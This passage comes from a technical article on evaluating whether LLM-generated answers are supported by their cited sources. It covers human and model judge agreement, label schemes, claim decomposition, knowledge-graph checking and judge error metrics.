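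Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each judge had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is about 0.33 for the three grades. Merging partial support with no support raises it to 0.47, and merging partial support with full support raises it to 0.37. The judges therefore agreed better on whether a passage supports all of a sentence than on whether it supports any of it.

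#### Showing humans the model's label

Agreement rose to 72% when the human judges could see GPT-4o's label. Cases where GPT-4o chose "partial" and the human chose "none" fell from 15.1% to about 8.5% of pairs, while cases where GPT-4o chose "full" and the human chose "none" rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%. The topics differed between the two conditions, so the comparison isn't perfect. The judges still rejected what looked like serious mistakes, but seeing the label probably made them more willing to accept a doubtful "partial", so the 72% is weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels were right.

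#### The re-check of 537 pairs

Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements between the judges from each topic to find out who was right. A second human and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, each judged the resulting 537 pairs from scratch.

| Third judge | Original condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with first human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | from scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Second human | label visible | 0.27 | 0.07 |
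| Llama 3.1 405B | from scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | label visible | 0.46 | −0.06 |

These figures are low mainly because the sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human disagreed, so a third judge can match at most one of them on each pair. In the from-scratch condition, the second human matched GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and the first human on 31%, and all three chose different labels on the other 18%. The kappa of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that two people usually agree no better than chance. If the second human had accepted every label on which the first human and GPT-4o agreed, the two humans would have matched on roughly 70% of all pairs.

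Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The re-check supports a weaker conclusion, because the judges differed in which label they chose most often. Among these disputed pairs, the first human chose "no support" for 47%, the two models chose "partial support" for about half, and the second human chose "full support" for half. The second human agreed with GPT-4o more often but was more lenient than either of the original judges. Llama may be close to GPT-4o only because the two models share labelling tendencies.

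Some disagreements were simple mistakes. One human judge missed a passage stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. Another marked a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage didn't mention Styles. Better label definitions would not prevent such mistakes, but they could help with other cases. One answer said Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in her choices, and the passage quoted someone calling her "way less naive". The human chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support", which fits the written definition better.

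#### Rankings of systems

Despite these disagreements, humans and GPT-4o ranked the submissions similarly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79 in both conditions. A lenient judge and a strict one can produce the same ranking if each is equally lenient or strict with every system.

The 2025 track kept the three grades but used longer, multi-sentence questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares NIST's judges with the open model GPT-OSS 120B on 17 questions. It again reports high rank agreement for whole submissions and more variation on individual questions, but it does not report how often the model and NIST's judges chose the same label.

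The model was again more lenient. On the track's support score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives half credit for partial support, the best submission got 0.84 from humans and 0.95 from the model. Individual systems could also change rank substantially, with one rising from 17th place and a score of 0.48 under human judges to 6th place and 0.79 under the model. A similar overall ranking is therefore not enough to settle which of two particular systems is better.

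### How CAQA builds its four categories

Human labels for partial support are expensive and, as TREC found, inconsistent. Hu and colleagues avoid most of the labelling by building examples whose category they know in advance. They start with existing questions, each paired with a formal query to Freebase, a knowledge graph. They often extend the query so that the answer depends on more facts. Running the query returns the answer and the facts that lead to it.

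The facts that the query returns form the supportive version. Hu and colleagues then edit them to make the other three:

- Partially supportive: they delete a fact, or a chain of facts, that the answer needs.
- Contradictory: they replace the answer with something else of the same type, such as one director with another.
- Irrelevant: they substitute a different set of facts that shares only the starting entity with the original.

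ChatGPT turns each set of facts into prose that serves as the citation. This produces 161,174 examples, of which 33,933 are partially supportive. In one of these, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation lists him only as one of the film's stars.

Two of the edits produce labels with slightly unusual meanings. Swapping the answer creates a real contradiction only if the question has one right answer. If a film had two directors, a source that named one would not contradict a claim that named the other. Hu and colleagues define "contradictory" as evidence that leads to a different answer, which is a weaker standard than evidence that the claim is false.

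"Partially supportive" also means something different from TREC's "partial support". TREC's label means that the source supports part of the sentence, while CAQA's means that the source has only some of the facts needed to reach the claim. Suppose a chatbot claims that the designer of a bridge was born in Leeds, and the source names the designer but gives no birthplace. CAQA would count the source as partially supportive because it contains one of the two facts needed. A TREC judge could reasonably choose "no support", since a reader learns nothing about where the designer was born.

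#### How judges score on each category

Hu and colleagues tested 25 automatic judges. For each category, they report an F1 score, which combines how often a judge is right when it uses that label with the share of that category's examples it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Judge | Supportive | Partially supportive | Contradictory | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 0.771 | 0.456 | 0.745 | 0.473 |
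| GPT-4, a few examples | 0.794 | 0.520 | 0.728 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.769 | 0.445 | 0.598 | 0.626 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.544 | 0.049 | 0.130 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on CAQA | 0.946 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.934 |

Without training, even the best judges did poorly on partial support. They usually labeled it as full support, often because the citation and the answer shared key words. In the example about Heath Ledger, the source includes the actor's name and the film's title but not the character's name, which a judge can easily miss.

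Training improves a model's ability to recognise partial support, but most of the improvement disappears on other data. Hu and colleagues labelled 215 examples from an earlier benchmark, ALCE, by hand. Vicuna-13B, a small open model trained on CAQA, scored 0.923 for partial support on CAQA's own test set and 0.24 on the ALCE examples. Further training on a small number of ALCE examples raised this to only 0.36. The model had probably learned to recognise the way Hu and colleagues edit their facts. All these models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the drop is a reason to be cautious about any judge tested only on synthetic examples.

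Hu and colleagues also tried a finer measure on 200 partially supportive examples. They divided each answer into small facts and measured what share of them had support. Human annotators put the share at 0.58, while GPT-4's estimate was 0.84. The models trained on CAQA's four labels gave estimates of 0.18 or 0.19, so training on labels for whole answers did not teach them to judge the separate facts. The closest automatic estimate was 0.44, from AutoIS, an older judge that only answers whether a source supports a statement.

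### What an extra boundary costs

Each extra label adds at least one boundary that judges can draw in different places. The three grades at TREC led to a lot of disagreement, but *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports high agreement with almost the same scale. Two people and a model judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims, using the labels "fully supported", "partially supported", and "not supported or contradicted". The two people agreed on 91.4% of the claims (kappa 0.85). The model agreed with one of them on 91.4% (kappa 0.86) and with the other on 88.6% (kappa 0.81).

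The material was probably easier to judge, because people are less likely to overlook something in a quotation chosen to support one claim than in a long passage cited for a whole sentence. The sample also contained equal numbers of claims that the model had labelled fully and partially supported, which would not be the natural proportion. Still, the result shows that people can apply a three-grade scale consistently.

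Having only two labels doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from systems that write research reports. The researchers and a model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements on full support, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Many of the problem claims came from one system, Elicit, whose wording the researchers found confusing. Without its claims, agreement rose to 75% and 81% with the same labels.

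Even with two labels, it can be hard to decide what counts as "supported". *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports 87.8% agreement between two people on 49 claims. Three model judges agreed with one of these people on 90.1% to 95.0% of a separate sample of 101 claims, but GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the other person had accepted. The audit attributes this to the model applying a rule against overstated claims more strictly. A developer who needs consistent labels would have to define overstatement, however many labels there are.

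People also differ in strictness. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, three annotators used four labels for 105 claims. One of them gave the top label, "supported", to only 24.8% of the claims, far less often than the other two. When "supported" and "partially supported" were combined, all three agreed on 85.7% of the claims. Combining the labels hid most of the difference in strictness, which helps when reporting a headline figure, but it also hid how many claims had full support.

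#### Rare labels

*SimInter* reports its highest agreement for contradiction, at 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays stable when one label is much more common than the others. This score is less impressive than it looks because only 1.3% of claims were contradicted. Annotators who almost never use a label will agree on nearly every claim, even if they find different contradictions.

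A more balanced sample gives a better test. For *LLMpedia*, human experts reviewed a model's verdicts on 99 claims, 33 each labelled supported, refuted and insufficient. They agreed with at least 87.9% of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts. They most often disagreed with the model about whether evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it. The experts saw the model's verdict before giving their own, as in TREC's second condition, so they would probably have agreed with it less often if they had labelled the claims independently.

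A boundary has to come from gold labels, meaning labels that humans have checked against an agreed definition. Adding more judges doesn't settle where it belongs. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote only averages the judges' personal thresholds. If most of the judges accept overstated claims, those claims will pass.

### Choosing labels for a purpose

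Two labels suit a decision with two outcomes, such as whether to publish an answer or send it back for checking. They also suit a headline figure for the share of claims that are fully supported. Partial support should then count as no support, because readers will rely on the whole claim and because TREC's judges agreed better on whether a claim was fully supported. Two labels work best when each claim contains a single fact, since such claims are rarely only partly supported.

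Labels that distinguish kinds of error are more useful to a developer who wants to repair a system. If many claims are contradictory, the model may be misreading its sources or mixing up figures. If many are extrapolatory, the search may be returning the wrong pages, or the model may be adding details from memory. The distinction also matters to readers in fields such as medicine, where a wrong dose is more urgent than an uncited remark. But contradictions can be rare. At *SimInter*'s rate of 1.3%, a developer would need to check about 2,300 claims to find 30 contradictions.

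Grades of support make sense when the unit is a whole sentence or when several links together support it. They can also show progress that a yes-or-no label would miss, such as a system moving from no support to partial support. CAQA's four labels serve both purposes, but before using them a developer should check that judges can recognise partial support in the system's real output.

#### Separate yes-or-no questions

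An evaluator can also avoid choosing a scale in advance by asking the judge separate questions and recording every answer:

1. Is the source relevant to the claim?
2. Does it support the whole claim?
3. Does it support any part of the claim?
4. Does it conflict with any part of the claim?

The second question alone gives the two-label scheme. The second and third together give TREC's grades, and the second and fourth give AttrScore's labels. The first question separates a page about the wrong bridge from a page about the right bridge that doesn't name the designer. For the claim about steel and upkeep, the answers would be yes, no, yes and no. An evaluator can later combine the answers into whichever labels a report needs.

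Relevance and support need separate questions because a source can closely match a claim's topic without supporting the claim. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 860 works by five Chinese prose writers, who often return to the same themes. It uses yes-or-no judgements to measure how much of the necessary evidence a system finds and how much of what it retrieves is useful. One system, HippoRAG2, found 88.3% of the evidence, but only 2.1% of what it retrieved supported the answer. Another, Mem0, retrieved a larger share of useful material (20.2%) but found only 65.4% of the evidence. HippoRAG2 gave better answers, so a single relevance score that penalised it for the extra material would be of little use to its developers.

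In Wu and colleagues' study, human and model judges agreed 91.2% of the time on whether a system had found the evidence and 88.4% of the time on whether its material was useful. Finer scales for relevance can be much harder to apply. At TREC 2025, where judges graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a question each covered, the best automatic judge matched the human grade only 34% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but asking whether a passage addresses a claim is probably safer than using a five-point scale.

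*SEVA* keeps the main label simple in another way, by adding the type of error to a yes-or-no label. It also marks each part of a claim as supported or unsupported and suggests a correction. A developer can count the yes-or-no labels for a headline figure and use the other fields to find and fix errors.

Separate questions take more time, and the answers can be inconsistent. A judge might answer that a source supports the whole claim and also that it conflicts with part of it. This inconsistency reveals a mistake that a single label would have hidden, so the evaluator can send the claim to a second judge. If there is time for only two questions, the second and fourth are usually the best choice. TREC's judges disagreed most on the third, and splitting sentences into smaller claims makes it largely unnecessary.

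## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the reference for each

The share of supported claims in an answer depends on what the evaluator counts as one claim. If the whole Quay Street answer counts as one claim, it is labelled "contradictory" because the length is wrong, and a reader learns nothing about the other four sentences. Labelling each sentence is more informative, but "It is made of steel and needs little upkeep" still gets one label for two facts.

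The smallest unit in common use is the atomic fact, a short sentence with one piece of information. Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues introduced it in *FActScore* (2023). They split a long text, such as a biography, into atomic facts and calculate the share that a trusted source supports. In the Quay Street answer, only the mixed sentence needs splitting, into "It is made of steel", which is attributable, and "it needs little upkeep", which is extrapolatory.

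| Unit | Claims | Fully supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sentence | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Atomic fact | 6 | 2 | 33% |

The share rises from 1 in 5 to 2 in 6 even though the chatbot's text is the same. Splitting can also lower a score, because a sentence with three invented details counts as one failure before splitting and three after. So two scores are comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

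### How to split a sentence

A splitter has to separate joined statements, replace pronouns and keep qualifiers. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to split a conjunction when its parts could get different labels, as "steel" and "little upkeep" do. If the splitter leaves such a sentence whole, the judge may accept all of it when the evidence supports only one part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that forcing every claim into a template with six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) causes the opposite problem, breaking short claims into fragments too vague to check. Letting the number of facts vary avoided the largest losses.

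Each claim must also make sense without the sentences around it, so "it is made of steel" becomes "the Quay Street footbridge is made of steel". *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of doing this on 635 sentences split by hand. Models did best when they replaced the pronouns in a separate step and then split one sentence at a time. Even in context, it is sometimes unclear what a word refers to. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe a splitter called Claimify in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. It extracts a claim only when confidence in the correct reading is high. This avoids testing a claim that the answer never made, but it leaves some text without a label, and the evaluator should report this.

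Qualifiers, such as dates and exclusions, are the hardest part of an answer to split. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, an earlier system, writes claims as triplets of subject, relation and object, so "France, has population of, 64.5 million" is one triplet, and the year and the exclusion go in others. A source that counts the overseas departments would give a higher figure and seem to contradict the first triplet. VeriScore, another system, keeps everything in one sentence, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the triplet as qualifiers and checks each part, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units fail.

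Outright mistakes in splitting seem to be fairly rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that needed surrounding context. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, had faults in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the affected passages' scores by an average of 0.07, which is an average of 0.006 across all 120.

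Acceptable splits can still differ a lot. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of them.

### What splitting does to scores

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger applied three splitters to the same 200 answers from GPT-4. RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims, TriQua 10,032 and VeriScore 10,686, or roughly 26 to 53 per answer. The two splitters that extracted more claims also had a higher share that followed from the original answer. A model judged that 98.5% of TriQua's claims and 97.0% of VeriScore's did, compared with 92.9% of RefChecker's triplets.

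They also tested the effect of the counting unit on 157 ChatGPT biographies whose atomic facts people had already scored. With the same extracted claims and the same judge, they counted either whole claims or each triplet and qualifier separately. Across five judge models, the average gap from the human score was 0.092 to 0.101 for whole claims and 0.079 to 0.085 for the smaller units. The comparison favours smaller units because the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts, but it shows that the unit alone can change the gap by one or two percentage points.

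#### Whether splitting makes judges more accurate

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies report gains from splitting and others losses. An early test in *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller judges, at two to four times the cost. In a newer comparison in *TriQua*, which used short claims that came with their evidence, the largest judge, Qwen3.5-397B, had an F1 score of 86.2 on unsplit claims and 81.1 to 85.9 after splitting. A smaller model from the same family lost more, falling from 87.6 to at most 83.5. One rejected part was enough to reject a whole claim, so every extra part gave the judge another chance to reject a sound claim by mistake.

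*CREDENCE* (2026) instead reports gains, using a judge with only 8 billion parameters. The gains range from 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where most claims already contain a single fact, to 25.8 on SciFact, a set of dense scientific claims. Their size is hard to interpret because the paper describes two incompatible ways of recombining the labels. If two parts of a claim are supported and one is refuted, a majority vote labels the whole claim "supported", while the other rule labels it "refuted".

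The way evidence reaches the judge may explain much of the disagreement. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. A model then judged whether the original rumours were true or false:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
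| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence and a human label | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence and a model's label | 0.596 |
| Smaller claims, each with its own evidence and no label | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims, each with all the evidence and a model's label | 0.434 |

The human labels reveal much of the answer, so 0.627 is an upper limit. The result with a model's labels is more realistic, although people still selected the evidence and the result varied a good deal between runs. Repeating all the evidence for every small claim hurt results most when a model supplied the labels. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, repeating the evidence without any labels lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

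Splitting is therefore most useful for long answers, where the aim is to find the faulty part and each part can have its own evidence. A strong judge can usually check a short claim without splitting it. For cases in between, a developer without gold labels can use the judge's confidence to choose how finely to split, since *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests that confidence tracks accuracy at different levels of splitting.

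### Finding facts in a knowledge graph

ClaimVer, the system by Dammu and colleagues, doesn't need the answer to cite anything. It looks for evidence in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as triplets, in these steps:

1. It finds the names of people, places and other entities in the text and replaces pronouns with the names they refer to.
2. It links each entity to its entry in Wikidata.
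3. It searches outward from all the linked entries at once until the paths meet. A path between two entries can have at most three hops, and the search keeps at most four paths. Looser limits brought in less relevant facts.
4. It gives the text and the triplets to a language model, which splits the text and labels the claims in a single call. For each claim, the model returns the exact words, a label, the relevant triplets and a short explanation.

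Dammu and colleagues combined splitting and labelling to save the time and money that separate calls for every claim would take. But this means a developer can't inspect or correct the split before the judge uses it. The split is also hard to control, and the best of their models reproduced the exact wording of the reference split for only 1,031 of 1,677 test claims.

In one of the ClaimVer paper's own examples, the text says that Airbus, "based in Blagnac, France, a suburb of Toulouse", has significant activity across Europe and produces about half of the world's jet airliners. ClaimVer splits this into three claims, but only the last contains the name Airbus, so the claim about Blagnac makes no sense by itself. ClaimVer labels that claim attributable based on three triplets, which record that one Airbus company is in France, that another has its headquarters in Toulouse and that Blagnac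 is in France. None of them places Airbus in Blagnac or identifies Blagnac as a suburb of Toulouse. Dammu and colleagues concede that the claim could be split further, and testing those two points separately would have made the missing evidence easier to notice.

#### How gaps become extrapolatory labels

If the search finds no relevant triplet, ClaimVer labels the claim extrapolatory. It gave this label to the claims about Airbus's activity in Europe and its share of jet production, and to a claim that Crater Lake is famous for its deep blue colour. In a text linking autism to vaccines, ClaimVer found a triplet that contradicted the link, but it labelled two other claims extrapolatory because the graph lacked evidence for them. Dammu and colleagues point out that research does show a rise in autism cases, mostly because of more testing.

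A claim may be labelled extrapolatory because Wikidata lacks the fact, the system linked a name to the wrong entry, or the connection is more than three hops long. The search looks for paths between entities, so it would probably also miss facts about a single entity, such as the length of a bridge. The high share of extrapolatory claims in the test data therefore reflects the limits of the graph and the search as much as the content of the texts. Before treating these claims as a model's additions, an evaluator should check a sample of them against ordinary web pages.

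#### Graph or cited passage

A knowledge graph pools facts from many sources, so it can support a claim that no single page covers. It also saves the judge from reading long documents. But a reader can't easily tell where a triplet came from. With a cited passage, the reader can open the page, read the surrounding text and decide whether to trust the publisher. ClaimVer does not cite articles, although Dammu and colleagues say a graph with good records of its sources could make such citations possible.

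The choice of reference also determines what the check measures. A check against Wikidata measures only agreement with Wikidata, so an answer can pass even if all its links are useless. To find out whether the Quay Street chatbot cites its sources properly, the judge has to check each claim against the page the chatbot linked to. A graph like Wikidata is better suited to text without links that mentions many well-known people, places and organisations.

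### Claims with several citations

Yue and colleagues judge each link alone, but other methods combine the sources. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a method for training research agents, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) combine all the texts a sentence cites into one passage and ask a judge whether the passage supports the sentence. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *CiteEval* that the automatic version of AIS uses both approaches. It combines the sources to test whether they fully support the sentence, which they call citation recall. It then tests each source alone to find links that contribute nothing, which they call citation precision.

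Joining the sources before checking a claim is a fairer test of support, but it can hide a conflict. If one page gives a bridge's length as 150 metres and another gives 120, a judge may find the figure that matches the claim and stop reading. Checking the claim against one source at a time therefore makes contradictions easier to find.

After splitting, each half of the earlier sentence about the benefits of cycling inherits both links. The page on heart health doesn't address the cholesterol claim, but this is not an error. The evaluator should count a claim as supported if any of its links, or several together, support it.

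### Long sources

The evidence for a claim may be anywhere in a cited document. Some evaluators save time by showing the judge only the opening, which inflates the measured rate of unsupported citations "severalfold", according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. The paper instead splits each passage into 600-character windows that start 300 characters apart, and counts a claim as supported if any window supports it. The overlap keeps most sentences whole in at least one window. A claim that combines facts from distant paragraphs would still fail in every window, so a judge that can read the full document works better for such claims.

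Passage length also matters when the model chooses its citations. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) varies this length and finds that attribution quality changes substantially while answer correctness stays stable. The best length roughly matches the span of text a claim depends on. A benchmark with one fixed length can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

### Which sentences need a source

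Some sentences have no link and don't need one. Zhu and colleagues have a judge model decide which sentences need a citation. A sentence needs one if it introduces a concrete fact, such as a number, a comparison or an experimental result, but not if it is a transition, repeats the question or sums up claims that already have citations. Under this rule, "It is the city's most popular bridge" needs a citation because it makes a comparison, while "You asked about the Quay Street footbridge" does not.

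In their scoring, an uncited sentence gets 0 if it needed a source and 1 if it didn't. Giving full marks to sentences that need no source can inflate an answer's average. An answer with one supported and one unsupported citation averages 0.5, but adding two transition sentences raises this to 0.75. Xu and colleagues suspect that a similar rule in an earlier measure explains why it favoured LongCite, a family of models that write long answers with many uncited sentences. On their own scale from 0 to 1, LongCite-8B scored 0.846 when only sentences with citations counted and 0.559 when missing citations counted against it. Leaving sentences that need no source out of the average avoids the inflation.

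#### CiteEval's objection

Xu and colleagues object more broadly to judging every sentence only against its cited sources. They had annotators decide where each statement in 1,200 answers came from:

- retrieved passages (87.0%);
- earlier statements in the answer (9.3%), such as the result of a calculation;
- the model's own knowledge (3.1%), such as the chemical formula of phenol when the passages give only its molar mass;
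- the user's question (0.6%).

They treat only statements from retrieved passages as suitable for citation scoring. They also compare a citation with the other passages the model could have used. In one example, a film script supports a statement about inertia, so a test of support alone would give it full marks, even though a physics textbook among the retrieved passages would be a better source.

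CiteEval's automatic measure had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of individual statements, compared with at most 0.46 for AttrScore's labels. The comparison somewhat favours CiteEval, because the human raters followed its guidelines and considered factors such as credibility and redundancy, which AttrScore was not meant to measure.

The objection is convincing for repeated questions and for calculations whose inputs already have sources, but weaker for statements from the model's own knowledge. A reader can't tell whether the formula for phenol came from reliable memory or a guess, and exempting such statements would reward a model for adding facts from memory. Zhu and colleagues' rule would require a citation for the formula. For attribution scoring, it is safer to label such claims unattributed and report them separately from sentences that need no source.

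### Finding a source for faulty sentences

Sometimes a citation points to the wrong passage when a better one is available. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* tests a simple repair, which searches the other retrieved passages for one that shares words with the claim and moves the citation there if a judge approves. On questions about research papers, the top search result was a passage that people had marked as supporting evidence 69% of the time. The judge is essential because a passage that contradicts a claim often uses the same words as one that supports it. In real output, however, most of the claims that the judge correctly rejected had no supporting passage.

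Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, propose linking even these sentences to the part of the source that best helps a reader check them. For the false claim that the Quay Street bridge is 150 metres long, this would be the sentence that gives 120 metres. Two experts sorted the unfaithful sentences in 45 summaries by the kind of passage that was most useful:

| Kind of passage | Share | Example for "The mayor introduced a new climate initiative" |
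|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11% | The mayor denied any such plans |
| Near match | 36% | The prime minister announced the initiative |
| Expected place | 36% | The only sentence about the mayor, which doesn't mention climate |
| None | 17% | Nothing relevant in the source |

In the four-label scheme, the last two kinds would be extrapolatory. A near match usually would be too, since the mayor and the prime minister could both have announced initiatives. A developer can use the extra detail to tell whether the model confused two people or invented the event. People also needed 30% less time to check sentences against long documents when they had links of this kind.

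Models were only moderately good at finding the passages. The best one tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.61, though the annotators often disagreed about which sentences to include. A link to a near match could also mislead readers, who normally assume a linked passage supports the claim, so the display needs to show the claim's label beside the link.

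## Choosing and testing the judge

After an evaluator splits an answer into claims and pairs each claim with a reference, a judge labels the claims. The choice of judge can matter as much as all the earlier choices combined. In one comparison, one judge labeled about 3% of the citations in a set of answers as unsupported, while another labeled about 18% of them as unsupported.

### Kinds of judge

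Researchers test every other judge against labels from people, although two careful people can disagree, as the TREC judges did. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so most evaluators have people label a sample and use a model to label the rest.

The cheapest models are inference models, which return a probability for each of the three natural language inference labels. They give the same result on every run, but many were trained on pairs of short sentences and can fail on longer material. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested this using AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one (0.5 is chance). One inference model scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but only 0.53 on a set of long answers. On the same long answers, BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are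 in wording and meaning, scored 0.91. Another inference model, trained on FEVER, scored 0.72 on them, so not all inference models dropped to near chance.

Small fine-tuned models learn the task from claims paired with documents, and MiniCheck is the best-known series. A common test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of human-labelled claims. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained to write out its reasoning before choosing a label. A version trained to give only the label scored 57.5%.

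A large general model can judge claims without training if the evaluator prompts it with the label definitions, the claim and the reference. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, a prompted model's performance didn't collapse on the long answers. But it cost about 100 times as much as the smaller scorers, wasn't the best on every dataset and could give different labels on repeated runs.

#### Aligning the evidence part by part

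A single label doesn't tell a developer which words the judge checked. *SEVA* addresses this with a model that aligns each part of a claim with the source. Given the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" and the source "60% of subjects showed improvement", it returns:

- a match between "60% of participants" and "60% of subjects";
- no match for "significantly improved";
- the label "not attributable", with a confidence of 0.85;
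- an error type, "scope inflation", and a suggested fix, which is to remove "significantly".

For the sentence about the Quay Street footbridge, a judge of this kind should find a match in the source for "made of steel" but not for "needs little upkeep".

The alignment makes a judge's mistakes easier to find but not less frequent. On ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims, SEVA had an F1 score of 69.0, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck, a larger model trained on 57,000 examples rather than 5,000. SEVA also chooses "not attributable" too often, which the SEVA paper traces to a training reward that graded rejections in more detail than acceptances.

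They also report an alignment quality of 0.997 out of 1, but this mostly measures form. The scoring rule checks that each entry contains text of a plausible length and a valid status. It doesn't check whether the two passages match, so a developer should read a sample of the alignments before relying on them.

### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge can accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones, and a single score may not show which error it makes. Suppose people have checked 100 claims and found that the sources support 60 of them. A lenient judge accepts all 60, but also 24 of the 40 unsupported claims. A strict judge accepts only 43 of the 60 and none of the unsupported ones. Both judges have an F1 score of about 0.83 when supported claims are the positive class.

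| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, accepted (true positives, TP) | 60 | 43 |
| Supported, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 0 | 17 |
| Unsupported, accepted (false positives, FP) | 24 | 0 |
| Unsupported, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 16 | 40 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Pass-rate drift | +24 points | −17 points |

**F1**, calculated here for the supported claims, comes from three of these counts:

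F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The lenient judge's F1 is 120 / (120 + 24 + 0), and the strict judge's is 86 / (86 + 0 + 17). Both come to 0.83. The formula leaves out true negatives, so a judge gets no direct credit for correctly rejecting a claim. If F1 is calculated for the unsupported claims instead, the lenient judge scores 0.57 and the strict one 0.82.

**Cohen's kappa** again corrects for agreement by chance. The strict judge and the people agree on 83 claims. The people accept 60% of claims and the judge accepts 43%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.486. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486) = 0.67.

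**Pass-rate drift** is the judge's acceptance rate minus the human acceptance rate. The lenient judge accepts 84% of claims, 24 points too many, and the strict judge accepts 43%, 17 points too few. The lenient judge would therefore report nearly twice as many supported claims as the strict one, a difference that F1 alone doesn't show. Zero drift doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because ten wrong acceptances and ten wrong rejections cancel out.

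### AttrScore's training and tests

In 2023, Yue and colleagues had almost no labelled examples of real attribution errors, so they built a training set of about 64,000 examples from other tasks. They took 20,000 each from question answering, fact-checking and natural language inference, and 3,800 from summarisation. They turned the question-answering data into examples of all three labels, as with the claim about the apostle Paul's thorn. They made contradictory examples by replacing the answer in either the claim or the passage, and extrapolatory ones by swapping the passage for a search result that didn't contain the answer.

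A small language model supplied the replacements, following examples such as "1358" for "1949", and ChatGPT turned the short answers into full sentences. These errors are cruder than most real ones. For scientific claims, the "extrapolatory" evidence was a random sentence from another paper's abstract, so a model can reject it without reading closely. The labels were also noisy. Yue and colleagues checked 50 examples from a test set they had built the same way, and 84% had the right label.

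Their more realistic test has 242 examples, which they took from Microsoft's New Bing search engine and labelled themselves. The table gives F1 for each label and overall accuracy, both as percentages.

| Judge | Attributable | Contradictory | Extrapolatory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 87.3 | 45.0 | 89.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted with three examples | 85.2 | 53.3 | 88.9 | 84.3 |
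| ChatGPT, prompted | 61.2 | 20.6 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Vicuna (13B), prompted | 54.4 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 41.4 |
| Vicuna (13B), fine-tuned | 69.4 | 37.7 | 79.9 | 72.1 |
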